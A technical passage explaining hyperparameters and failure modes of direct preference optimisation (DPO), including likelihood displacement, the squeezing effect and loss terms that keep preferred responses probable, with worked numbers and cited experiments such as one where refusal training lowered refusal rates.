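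A pair's weight in the gradient falls to half its starting value when β times the margin reaches 1.1. This happens at a margin of 11 when β = 0.1 and at 110 when β = 0.01, so a low β lets training move the policy much further from the reference.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the effect in almost the opposite way, with a small β weakening the preference signal and a large β making updates too aggressive. That is true of the raw gradient at the start of training. However, most developers use Adam or a variant of it, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. This largely cancels a constant factor such as β, but β still affects when pairs stop contributing to the gradient.

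The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is usually far lower in DPO than in ordinary fine-tuning. Mahadik and colleagues fine-tuned their starting checkpoints at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and centred their grid of DPO learning rates on 2 × 10⁻⁶. *Tulu 3* (2024) used 2 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO on its 70-billion-parameter model.

No setting was best everywhere in the grid that Mahadik and colleagues searched. The best learning rate tended to fall with model size, but it rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Settings that ranked high for the two smallest models tended to rank low for the three largest. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat quality but 2 × 10⁻⁶ for fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning. On another preference dataset, the setting that had been best for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models was the worst of the nine they compared. On the original dataset,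 the best β was 0.01 at every size, but this was the lowest value tried, so the optimum may be lower. They trained each setting with only one random seed.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction* found only modest differences between settings, but its task was to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and each response was a correct or incorrect label. A bad setting can do much more damage when responses are long and free-form.

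### How long to train

A pair with a single label has no finite best margin, so more training keeps widening margins after it has stopped improving the model. *Olmo 3* reports training for one epoch, or pass over the data, and tuning the number of pairs. Scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising at that point. The right stopping point depends on which abilities matter most.

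Others train for longer. *RainbowPO* (2024) found that three epochs worked best for its variant of DPO and that further training gave slightly worse results. An epoch is a poor unit for comparing runs because, at the same batch size, one pass over 260,000 pairs involves more updates than three passes over 60,000.

### Response length

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so raising the log-probability of each token by 0.01 adds 5 to the log-ratio of a 500-token response but only 1 to that of a 100-token response. The same per-token change therefore moves the margin more when the response is long. If the preferred responses are usually longer, the policy learns to write longer responses.

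One remedy is to divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, |y|:

loss = −average of log σ(β × [log-ratio(y_w)/|y_w| − log-ratio(y_l)/|y_l|])

*Tulu 3* found that the length-normalised loss performed best overall among the versions of DPO it tested, and *Olmo 3* uses it too. Normalising by length changes the scale of β, so copying a value between the normalised and standard losses would produce a very different run. For two 300-token responses, β = 5 in the normalised loss is equivalent to 5/300, or about 0.017, in the standard one.

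| | *Olmo 3* | Mahadik and colleagues (range searched) | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | length-normalised | standard | standard |
| β | 5 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Epochs | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Normalisation removes the arithmetic advantage of long responses, but the preferred responses in the data may still be longer. In the unfiltered data for Olmo 3, a fifth of the preferred responses were more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected responses they were paired with. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the developers removed pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. The filter lowered scores on some mathematics benchmarks, but the developers preferred the shorter answers when they read them, and the model was stronger after the subsequent reinforcement learning. *Eliminating Biased Length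 Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) found that a length-corrected form of DPO produced outputs about a third shorter than those of plain DPO.

### What to log

Computing the loss already gives the log-ratios and the margin. Measuring the KL divergence and response length requires generating text from the policy, but a few hundred prompts at each checkpoint are enough to show a trend.

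| Quantity | Healthy run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the preferred response | rises, or stays near zero | falls steadily |
| Log-ratio of the rejected response | falls moderately | falls without levelling off |
| Margin | rises from zero, then flattens | keeps growing while benchmark scores stall |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | rises above 50%, then levels off | is close to 100%, or far below accuracy on the training pairs |
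| KL divergence on fresh samples | grows slowly, then levels off | climbs sharply without better responses |
| Length of fresh samples | stays near the reference policy's | drifts upwards throughout training |

The two log-ratios need separate curves because the margin between them doesn't show whether each is rising or falling. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that the margin can grow even while both responses become less likely. A small fall in the preferred response's log-ratio is common and isn't by itself a reason to stop a run, but a continuing fall means that probability is moving to responses outside the pair.

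The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so the log-ratios of dataset responses cannot stand in for it. Estimating it requires sampling responses from the policy without altering its probabilities, then averaging their log-ratios. For example, four samples with log-ratios of 4, 9, −1 and 12 give an estimate of 6. No single value is right for every model, so the KL curve is most useful for comparing runs. If two runs produce equally good responses, the one with the lower divergence has changed the model less.

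Held-out accuracy is the share of pairs outside the training data that have a positive margin. It detects memorisation, but not shortcuts that the held-out pairs share with the training data. In the experiments by Curci and colleagues, accuracy was about 27% higher for the single-pair data than for the other kind. Margins were also higher, yet the models trained on single-pair data did worse on benchmarks. Held-out pairs from different generators would be a better test. Accuracy on human labels is also suspect if it is far above the rate at which labellers agree with one another.

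The loss has the same weakness, and it also depends on β. For the same policy, a margin of 5 gives a loss of 0.474 at β = 0.1 and 0.668 at β = 0.01. Mahadik and colleagues tested choosing the setting with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. On a scale from 0 for the best setting in the grid to 1 for the worst, the chosen settings averaged 0.62 for chat quality. For the smallest model, the chosen setting was the worst in the grid. Comparing only runs with the same β did not make the loss reliable.

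They recommend choosing between runs on several chat benchmarks, which mostly agreed with one another, and using other tests to check for lost abilities. Not every run has to finish, because the ranking of settings after about 30% of training resembled the final one, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 depending on model size. The setting that led at that point for the 4-billion-parameter model was still its best at the end, while the setting that had worked best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst one for the larger model.

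## Why preferred responses can lose probability

In likelihood displacement, preferred responses become less probable while the margin grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the dataset's preferred responses. Probabilities sum to 1, so other responses must gain whatever the preferred ones lose. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

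### One equation for two probabilities

The loss on a pair depends on a single quantity, the margin, but the policy has two probabilities to set. Asadi and colleagues illustrate the problem with conservative DPO, which has a finite target. In their example the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, with β = 1 and label noise ε = 1/11. The target odds are (1 − ε)/ε = 10, and the preferred response starts out twice as probable as the rejected one. The loss therefore reaches its minimum whenever

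π(y_w|x) = 20 × π(y_l|x)

Many pairs of probabilities satisfy this equation. Two of them are shown below.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Log-ratios | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| First solution | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 3.00 and 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Second solution | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.9958 | −1.61 and −3.91 | 2.30 |

The paper gives the second solution as 0.001 and 0.0002, which is a miscalculation, since the ratio of those numbers is only 5. Both responses gain probability in the first solution and lose it in the second. The gains are limited because the two probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, but the losses can bring both arbitrarily close to zero. Plain DPO has no finite target for the margin, but a real run stops at some finite margin, which can likewise be reached with both probabilities higher or both lower.

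RLHF removes this freedom because its reward model scores every response, including those outside the pair. In the example, the preferred and rejected responses have Bradley-Terry strengths of 10 and 1, but the label on that pair doesn't determine the strengths of the other responses. If each of the others had a strength of 0.3, the formula for the best policy would give the first solution. If each had a strength of 51, it would give the second, because judges would choose any of them over the preferred response 84% of the time and the preferred response should therefore lose probability.

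Asadi and colleagues add a second equation to the problem, an approach covered in "Fixing the probability shared by each pair of responses".

### A penalty on the dataset's responses alone

The usual derivation of DPO starts from a KL penalty over all possible responses. Asadi and colleagues prove that the same loss follows from a weaker objective, which penalises divergence only on the set S of responses to the prompt that appear in the dataset:

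E[r(x, y)] − β × Σ_{y in S} π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

At the optimum, moving a little probability between two responses that both have some must bring no gain. For a response in S, the marginal value of probability is r − β(log-ratio + 1). Setting this equal for two responses y and y′ in S cancels the constant and leaves

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β × [log-ratio(y) − log-ratio(y′)]

This is the only relation that DPO needs. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss exactly.

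The two objectives differ in how they treat responses outside S. Under the weaker one, such a response has a marginal value equal to its reward, with no penalty. Let r̂ be the highest reward outside S. Unless the responses in S are good enough to absorb all the probability, each of them ends with

log-ratio(y) = (r(x, y) − r̂)/β − 1

A second lemma is that if no response in S has a reward above r̂, every log-ratio in S is −1 or lower. Each of these responses, including the preferred ones, therefore has at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability at the optimum.

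The −1 arises because this partial sum is not a true KL divergence. For a response with reference probability q and new probability p, the penalty p log(p/q) is smallest at p = q/e rather than at p = q. In the full KL divergence, the same −1 applies to every response and drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds r̂ by more than β. With the numbers above, the rewards in the pair are 2.3 and 0. If r̂ is 2.3, the optimal probabilities are 0.0074 and 0.00037, so both responses lose. If r̂ is 0, the probabilities are 0.074 and 0.0037, and the preferred response gains. A small β makes losses much larger. At β = 0.1, a preferred response whose reward is 1 below r̂ has a log-ratio of −11, so its probability falls by a factor of about 60,000.

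The condition is easy to meet in principle, since the best of all possible responses is probably at least as good as any in a dataset. But the lemma describes only one of two objectives that lead to the same loss, and the other does not automatically reduce the probability of preferred responses. The lemma therefore shows that large drops in probability are compatible with a perfect fit to the data, but not that training will produce them. Asadi and colleagues note that they study optimal solutions, while gradient descent generally finds only local ones.

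### An average that cannot rise

Another argument applies when responses come from the reference policy. Their average log-ratio then equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive, so any change to the policy lowers their average log-probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews earlier work that identifies the average log-ratio with a KL divergence and concludes that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred responses.

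Preferred responses can gain probability even when the average log-ratio over all responses is negative, because they are a selected half of the data. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and training raises the preferred one to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.1. The log-ratios of trained to reference probability are then 0.59 and −1.61, which average −0.51.

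The argument does show when a fall should begin. If both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference policy, then on fresh pairs

average log-ratio of preferred responses = (average margin)/2 − KL(π_ref ‖ π)

With an average margin of 5, preferred responses lose probability on average once the divergence exceeds 2.5. A policy can widen the margin with little divergence if it changes only what distinguishes good responses from bad, but an aggressive run tends to change much else too, and so reach that threshold. When developers have first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, those responses are close to typical output of the reference policy, and the original argument applies more directly. Consistent with this, Ren and Sutherland (2024) report in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that longer fine-tuning before DPO makes the fall in probability worse.

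### Similar responses

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on interference between many examples or tokens, or on the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur without any of these. In their experiments, the model was given a statement and had to answer in one token whether it agreed. After one epoch of fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one preference pair, and repeated this for ten prompts.

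The table gives the largest average fall during training for some of the pairs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and Yes after a space |

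The fall in the last row is the largest, but it is benign because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer. In the other three rows, some of the probability moved to tokens that contradict the preferred token. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO and with models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning.

The explanation lies in how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector W_z, the unembedding. The dot product of the two is the token's logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, where W_w and W_l are the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. The logit of any token z therefore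 changes in proportion to

W_z · (W_w − W_l)

If the two tokens have similar vectors, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred answer.

In an invented example with one-dimensional vectors, the single coordinate measures denial, with Never at 3, No at 2 and Yes at −2. Training the model to prefer No over Never moves h in the direction 2 − 3 = −1, away from denial. A unit step changes the logits of Never, No and Yes by −3, −2 and +2. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.01, 0.85 and 0.14, they end at 0.0004, 0.10 and 0.90. Yes is now the most likely answer, even though the ratio of No to Never has risen from 85 to 231, as the loss requires.

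Real unembeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and training changes them too. The analysis by Razin and colleagues allows for this, though it simplifies by treating each hidden embedding as freely adjustable. For one-token responses, they prove that the preferred token's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

W_w · W_l + Σ_z π(z|x) × W_z · (W_w − W_l)

The sum runs over all the other tokens. The first term measures how similar the two answers are, and the second measures how strongly other likely tokens point in the direction of the update.

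For longer responses the hidden embeddings matter as well. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one, then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score predicts more displacement. In one test, the pairs in a standard preference dataset were ranked by score, and a model was trained separately on each of five groups of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. Ordering the groups by score gave exactly the same result as ordering them by displacement. Preferred responses lost a great deal of probability in the high-scoring groups and gained some in the low-scoring ones. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the two responses and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings,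 did not predict displacement.

In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models have positive dot products with one another, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Length differences therefore affect displacement as well as verbosity.

### Refusal training that weakened refusal

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, to refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench test set, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or non-refusal. The researchers always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. They trained on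 85% of the prompts.

On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on the held-out prompts. Safety training usually involves a trade-off with helpfulness, but nothing in this dataset rewarded helpfulness.

The cause was that more than 70% of the prompts had two refusals, because the models already refused most requests. For these prompts, the label recorded which refusal the reward model scored higher, and training pushed down one refusal in favour of a very similar one. As with No and Never, probability moved to the opposite kind of answer, in this case non-refusals. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

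Pairs of the same type also tended to have higher CHES scores, after an adjustment for length. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. The result held when they kept up to 15%, but not beyond. Adding a term that rewards the likelihood of the preferred response, one of the methods in "Keeping preferred responses probable", also raised the refusal rate, but by less than filtering did.

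The experiment used small models and a narrow dataset, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large training run on mixed data. But developers often build preference pairs the same way, by sampling several responses from a model that is already fairly safe and ranking them with a reward model. A safety dataset built this way needs a check on how many of its pairs contain two responses of the same type.

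### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland describe a mechanism that comes from the softmax. Lowering a token's log-probability by gradient descent changes the logits of all the tokens at that position. The rejected token's logit falls by η(1 − p_l), where p_l is its probability and η is the step size. Every other token's logit rises by η times its own probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase, which can lower the probability of all the rest.

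The effect depends on how likely the rejected token was. The table shows one step with η = 1 over four tokens, A to D, in two cases.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down the unlikely token D frees less than 0.01 of probability, yet A gains 0.09, mostly from B and C. Pushing down the likely token A spreads the probability it loses over all the others. Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected token always loses probability and the previously most likely alternative always gains it. The remaining tokens tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger when the distribution is sharply peaked and when the rejected token is already improbable.

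They use this to explain why every response they tracked in their own runs became less probable during DPO. The lost probability went to whichever token was already most likely at each position, and the resulting text may resemble neither response in the pair. They suggest this could be why some models start repeating phrases.

The update that raises the preferred response does not always offset the squeeze caused by lowering the rejected one. Where both responses share the same preceding text, the two updates cancel for every token except the preferred and rejected ones. If logits could move independently, the preferred token would then gain probability. Squeezing therefore cannot by itself explain the one-token experiments of Razin and colleagues, in which both answers follow the same prompt. After two longer responses diverge, they no longer share preceding text, so no upward push cancels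 the squeeze along the rejected response. Because the model uses the same parameters at every position, the squeeze also affects similar positions in other responses, including the preferred one.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the update on the rejected response as gradient descent with a negative learning rate. Near the minimum of a simple curved loss, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. A small positive η shrinks the error, but a negative η makes this factor greater than 1, so the error grows, fastest where the curvature is greatest. The paper attributes the squeezing effect to this growth. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that such negative updates also occur in machine unlearning and some forms of reinforcement learning,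 and that they lack the convergence guarantees of ordinary gradient descent.

Off-policy pairs are more prone to squeezing because the policy may assign very low probability to their rejected responses. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a reason why on-policy DPO often works better. But the pairs in the refusal experiment were on-policy, and similarity between the responses was still enough to cause severe displacement.

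### The pull of the rejected response

The two responses in a pair have the same weight in the gradient, but the effect on each token's logit also depends on the token's probability. The gradient with respect to a token's own logit is proportional to 1 minus that probability. If a preferred token has a probability of 0.95 and a rejected token 0.01, these factors are 0.05 and 0.99, so the gradient is about 20 times as large for the rejected token. Fine-tuning on preferred responses widens this imbalance because it makes their tokens more probable.

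The weight shrinks as the margin grows, but often too slowly. With β = 0.1, the rejected response may become thousands of times less probable before the weight halves. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to the gradient that remains. The problem arises with "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected response's share of the gradient remains disproportionately large and noisy.

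Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured this effect on Pythia-410M, a small open model, using 5,000 pairs from a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected responses by 26.35 on average and that of preferred responses by 11.90. The drop for preferred responses corresponds to a probability about 150,000 times lower. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85.

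Their remedy, Gate-DPO, weakens the update on a rejected response that is already improbable. It computes s, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and from that a gate:

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

The loss then multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by the gate g, and treats g as a constant when computing the gradient. The gate is 0.99 when s = 0.2, 0.5 when s = 0.1 and 0.08 when s = 0.05. It never falls below 0.007.

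The worked pair from the derivation of DPO has β = 0.1, log-ratios of 2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one, and a log-probability of −50 for the rejected response. If the rejected response has 20 tokens, s is 0.082 and g is 0.29. The gated margin is then 2 + 0.29 × 3 = 2.87 instead of 5. The push on the rejected response falls from 0.038 to 0.012, while the push on the preferred response rises slightly, from 0.038 to 0.043, because the smaller margin gives the pair a higher weight.

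A second version of the gate uses the 10th percentile of a response's token probabilities, which reflects its least likely tokens. The table shows the average changes in log-probability from the start of DPO. "Unrelated" refers to responses outside the pair.

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
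| Gate-DPO, whole response | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

IPO and the first version of Gate-DPO reached the same margin but had quite different effects on everything else. These measurements show that the margin alone does not determine the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The large drops in probability among unrelated responses are also a concern in their own right, and "Controlling responses that are not in the data" covers methods that address them.

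These runs lasted five or six epochs, much longer than the single pass that many developers use, so the falls are probably larger than in a typical run. Mouiche and Bahi also tested three other models, of up to 7 billion parameters, and found that gating consistently improved the likelihood of preferred responses, but the right threshold varies with the model and the data. When they combined the whole-response gate with an extended fine-tuning stage and a lower threshold, the gate barely activated on Pythia-410M, and preferred responses still lost 5.42. Gating also makes the loss harder to interpret. The gated margin is no longer the difference between two implicit rewards, so the loss is no longer the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the labels.

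### When displacement is harmless

A preferred response is usually one of a vast number of acceptable answers to a prompt. If training moves probability from that exact text to better answers or equally good paraphrases, the response's log-probability falls, but users lose nothing. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following and benchmark scores, which suggests that displacement in such settings is often benign.

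Raising the preferred response's probability can be the wrong aim if the policy already writes better answers than those in the dataset. Morimura and colleagues therefore filter out pairs whose preferred response is worse than the policy's own.

The two goals also differ in experiments. In the refusal experiment, supporting the likelihood of preferred responses stopped the damage, but better-chosen pairs produced a safer model. Ren and Sutherland report that a simple change to training improves alignment. When Mouiche and Bahi tested this change on Pythia-410M, as an extended fine-tuning stage before DPO, preferred responses lost 12.20, slightly more than under plain DPO. The two results come from different set-ups, but they suggest that a model can improve while its preferred responses keep losing probability.

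Displacement is probably most dangerous when there are few kinds of answer and some are opposites, such as yes and no or refusing and complying, because the probability lost by one kind has few others to move to. In open-ended writing, a good answer has many similar alternatives that could gain the probability it loses.

A developer cannot use the log-ratio of the preferred response to distinguish these cases, because the largest fall in the one-token experiments was also the most harmless. The developer has to check which responses gained probability. Sampling answers to the training prompts before and after DPO shows whether the new answers are paraphrases of the preferred responses, improvements on them or something worse. For safety data, the refusal rate on those prompts is a direct measure. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, Llama's refusal rate fell by more than half while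 the loss improved.

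## Keeping preferred responses probable

Developers can counter likelihood displacement by adding to the DPO loss a second term that depends only on the preferred response. The usual choice is the NLL term, the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response:

loss = L_DPO + α × L_NLL, where L_NLL = −average of log π(y_w|x)

The weight α sets how much the second term counts. In the example from Asadi and colleagues, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.004 for the preferred response fit the label equally well, but the NLL is 0.92 for the first and 5.52 for the second, so any positive α gives the first a lower total loss.

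Many papers call this the SFT term because supervised fine-tuning minimises the same quantity. Developers of large models also use it. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, reports adding it to DPO to keep good preferred responses from losing probability.

### A bound on divergence from the preferred responses

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, derive the NLL term from a constraint. Their method, Contrastive PO, was designed for machine translation. It treats the reference policy as uniform, so that the reference probabilities cancel and the preference loss depends only on the policy's log-probability gap, δ = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x):

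L_prefer = −average of log σ(β × δ)

Nothing in this loss keeps the policy close to a sensible starting point. Xu and colleagues therefore minimise it subject to a condition:

average of KL(π_w ‖ π) < ε

Here π_w is the distribution of preferred responses, and ε is the largest divergence allowed. Because π_w is the first argument, the divergence is large when the policy gives little probability to responses that are common among the preferred ones.

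A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the condition into a term of the loss, L_prefer + λ × (average KL − ε). For each prompt, the divergence expands to

KL(π_w ‖ π) = Σ_y π_w(y|x) log π_w(y|x) − Σ_y π_w(y|x) log π(y|x)

The first sum does not depend on the policy. The second, with its minus sign, is the expected negative log-likelihood of a preferred response, which the dataset estimates directly. Dropping the constants leaves

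L_prefer + λ × L_NLL

Xu and colleagues set λ to 1 and neither choose a value of ε nor adjust λ to meet one, so the term is a soft penalty. They describe ε as small, but assume that π_w gives the recorded response a probability of 1. Under that assumption, ε = 0.1 would require the policy to produce the exact wording of a typical preferred response about 90% of the time. For a response with a log-probability of −40, a realistic ε would be nearer 40.

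The argument for dropping the reference policy has a flaw. Xu and colleagues prove that L_prefer is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss with π_w as the reference policy. But if π_w gives the preferred response probability 1, it must give the rejected one probability 0, which makes the constant infinite and the bound meaningless. The case for Contrastive PO therefore depends on its experimental results.

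The experiments started from a 13-billion-parameter translation model and covered translation between English and five other languages. For about 2,000 sentences in each direction, Xu and colleagues used two automatic scorers to rate a human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by the starting model. The highest-rated translation became the preferred response and the lowest-rated became the rejected one. The table gives average scores from one of those scorers on separate test sets.

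| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| NLL term only | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| DPO with NLL term | 84.74 | 82.42 |
| Contrastive PO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

Neither DPO nor the NLL term helped much alone, but together they produced a clear gain when translating from English. The gain into English was smaller, at 0.93 points, which is below the 1.24-point difference that Xu and colleagues say matches human judgement about 80% of the time. Contrastive PO did at least as well as DPO with the NLL term while using half the memory, because it needs no reference policy.

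The scorer in the table also helped choose the training pairs, which could inflate the results. As a check, four bilingual speakers rated English translations of 400 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6. The average rating rose from 4.86 for the starting model to 5.16 for Contrastive PO.

### Protection against an adversarial reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reach the same term from a different problem. Preference labels say little about responses unlike those in the dataset, so a reward model may score such responses too highly. Their remedy is to choose the policy that does best under a deliberately unfavourable reward function:

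max over π, min over r, of L(r) + η × [E_π r − E_base r − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the labels, and η sets the strength of the protection. E_π r and E_base r are the expected rewards of responses from the policy and from a baseline distribution. Subtracting E_base r is necessary because preferences determine only differences between rewards.

The inner minimisation lowers the reward of whatever the policy tends to produce. If a response was preferred in its comparisons, lowering its reward also raises L(r), which limits the reduction. A response outside the data has no labels to limit this reduction, so its reward can fall much further. A policy that moves probability to such responses therefore does badly in the worst case.

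The problem looks hard to solve, but it simplifies in three steps.

1. Under certain conditions on the reward functions, the maximum and minimum can change places. The best policy for each r is then the familiar reweighting of the reference policy, and its expected reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z(x).
2. This leaves L(r) plus η times the average of β log Z(x) − r(x, y) over baseline responses. The reward is β times the log-ratio plus β log Z(x), so the difference equals −β times the log-ratio.
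3. Writing L(r) in terms of the policy turns it into the DPO loss. The reference policy's part of the remaining log-ratio is constant and drops out.

The result is

L_DPO − ηβ × average of log π(y|x), with y drawn from the baseline

If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, the second part is the NLL term with weight ηβ.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The preference data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. Any policy that gives the second response zero probability and the first a nonzero probability minimises the DPO loss, even if it produces the worst response half the time. With the NLL term, the only optimal policy always produces the best response.

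With N preference pairs, the learned policy's shortfall in true reward against any policy that the data cover well provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of functions considered and lies between 0 and R. The bound applies only to exact optima. It also contains a factor of (1 + eᴿ)², which is about 22,000 when R = 5, so it is too loose to predict a real model's performance.

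In experiments on two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, preferred responses stayed more probable with the NLL term than under DPO. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 150 held-out prompts and preferred the NLL method's answers in 56% of cases for one model and 54% for the other. With so few prompts, the sampling error is about four percentage points, so neither result clearly differs from an even split. Benchmark scores were also higher with the NLL term, mostly by small amounts. The gain was larger in a separate experiment on school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 45.3% with DPO to 49.9% with the NLL term.

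### A floor at the reference policy

The NLL term rewards every increase in the preferred response's probability, however high it already is. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the response becomes less probable than it was under the reference policy:

loss = −average of log σ(β × [margin − λ × max(0, −log-ratio(y_w))])

The penalty is zero while the preferred response's log-ratio is positive. When the log-ratio is below zero, each unit it falls reduces the quantity in square brackets by λ, in addition to reducing the margin.

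Take β = 0.1, λ = 5 and a margin of 5. The pair can reach that margin in different ways.

| Preferred log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Penalty | β × (margin − penalty) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| −3 | −8 | 15 | −1.0 | 1.313 |

DPO would give both cases a loss of 0.474. The penalty also changes the gradient. In the second case, the gradient with respect to the preferred response's log-probability has a magnitude of 0.44, six times the 0.07 for the rejected response. In the first case, both magnitudes are 0.038, as in DPO.

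The penalty sets only a soft floor on the preferred response's probability, because a further fall in the rejected response's probability can offset it. With the preferred log-ratio at −3, the loss returns to 0.474 if the rejected log-ratio drops to −23. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Rethinking DPO* that driving the rejected response's probability to zero still minimises the loss, whatever nonzero probability the preferred response has. They add that the penalty becomes substantial only when the preferred response's probability is close to zero. This limitation matters less for long responses, whose log-ratios can fall by 10 or more. At a log-ratio of −10, the penalty in this example would be 50, ten times the margin.

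Cho and colleagues propose a loss that gives a firmer floor. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

π_mix(y_l|x) = λ × π(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(y_l|x)

λ lies between 0 and 1. The mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, which limits how much the loss can be reduced by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the preferred response must keep at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability. With λ = 0.5, it can lose at most half of that probability. In a real run, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the guarantee does not apply to those pairs.

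DPOP usually means DPO-Positive, but *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the abbreviation for a method that penalises a response generated by the reference policy.

### Repeated training on reasoning problems

The clearest evidence for the NLL term comes from problems with checkable answers. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on its own solutions. The model wrote 30 step-by-step solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K dataset. Solutions with the right final answer became preferred responses and those with a wrong one became rejected responses, giving 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. Training used DPO with an NLL term divided by response length. Each round's model then wrote the solutions for the next round and served as the reference policy for that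 round.

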